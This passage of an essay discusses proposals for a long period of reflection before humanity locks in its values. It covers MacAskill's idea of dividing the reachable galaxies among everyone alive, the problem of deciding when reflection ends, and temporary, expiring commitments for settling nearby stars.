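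People who are certain they are right have little reason to wait before locking in their values. MacAskill notes that refusing to do so can seem reckless. A liberal who could make democracy permanent might not want to take even a small risk that fascists would win the debate in 500 years. A fascist would reason the same way about liberals. Waiting therefore appeals most to people who think they could be badly wrong, and they may not be the ones in power.

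### When would the waiting end?

Somebody would have to declare the reflection finished. If that takes a strong consensus, a small group can block it. Hanson points out that people who grew up with endless debate might come to think it ideal, and the reflection could then go on forever. If a bare majority is enough, that majority could stop the debate as soon as it is winning and forbid the futures that everyone else wants.

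MacAskill has suggested avoiding a single decision by dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade. He guessed that this would give each person about a thousand galaxies, but if only 20 billion galaxies are within reach, ten billion people would get two each. As in Nozick's framework, people could then go their own way, and each could stop reflecting when ready. But he worries that if there is a correct answer, many of them would fail to find it. They could also threaten one another.

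Stocker asks why people who were enjoying a 10,000-year philosophy project would ever want to stop. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests perhaps they never should. The reader would rather have viatopia "all the way down", a society that treats every answer as provisional, than a society that eventually commits to a vision it wrongly thinks is excellent. Total utilitarians would object if keeping every answer provisional meant never settling other stars.

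A society could expand without making a final choice if it could undo each step. MacAskill's series includes "explicitly temporary commitments" as a way to keep options open. For example, governments could agree to let people settle the nearest thousand stars under rules that expire after a century. But by then the settlers would have built cities and raised children there, and it would be very hard to make them leave.
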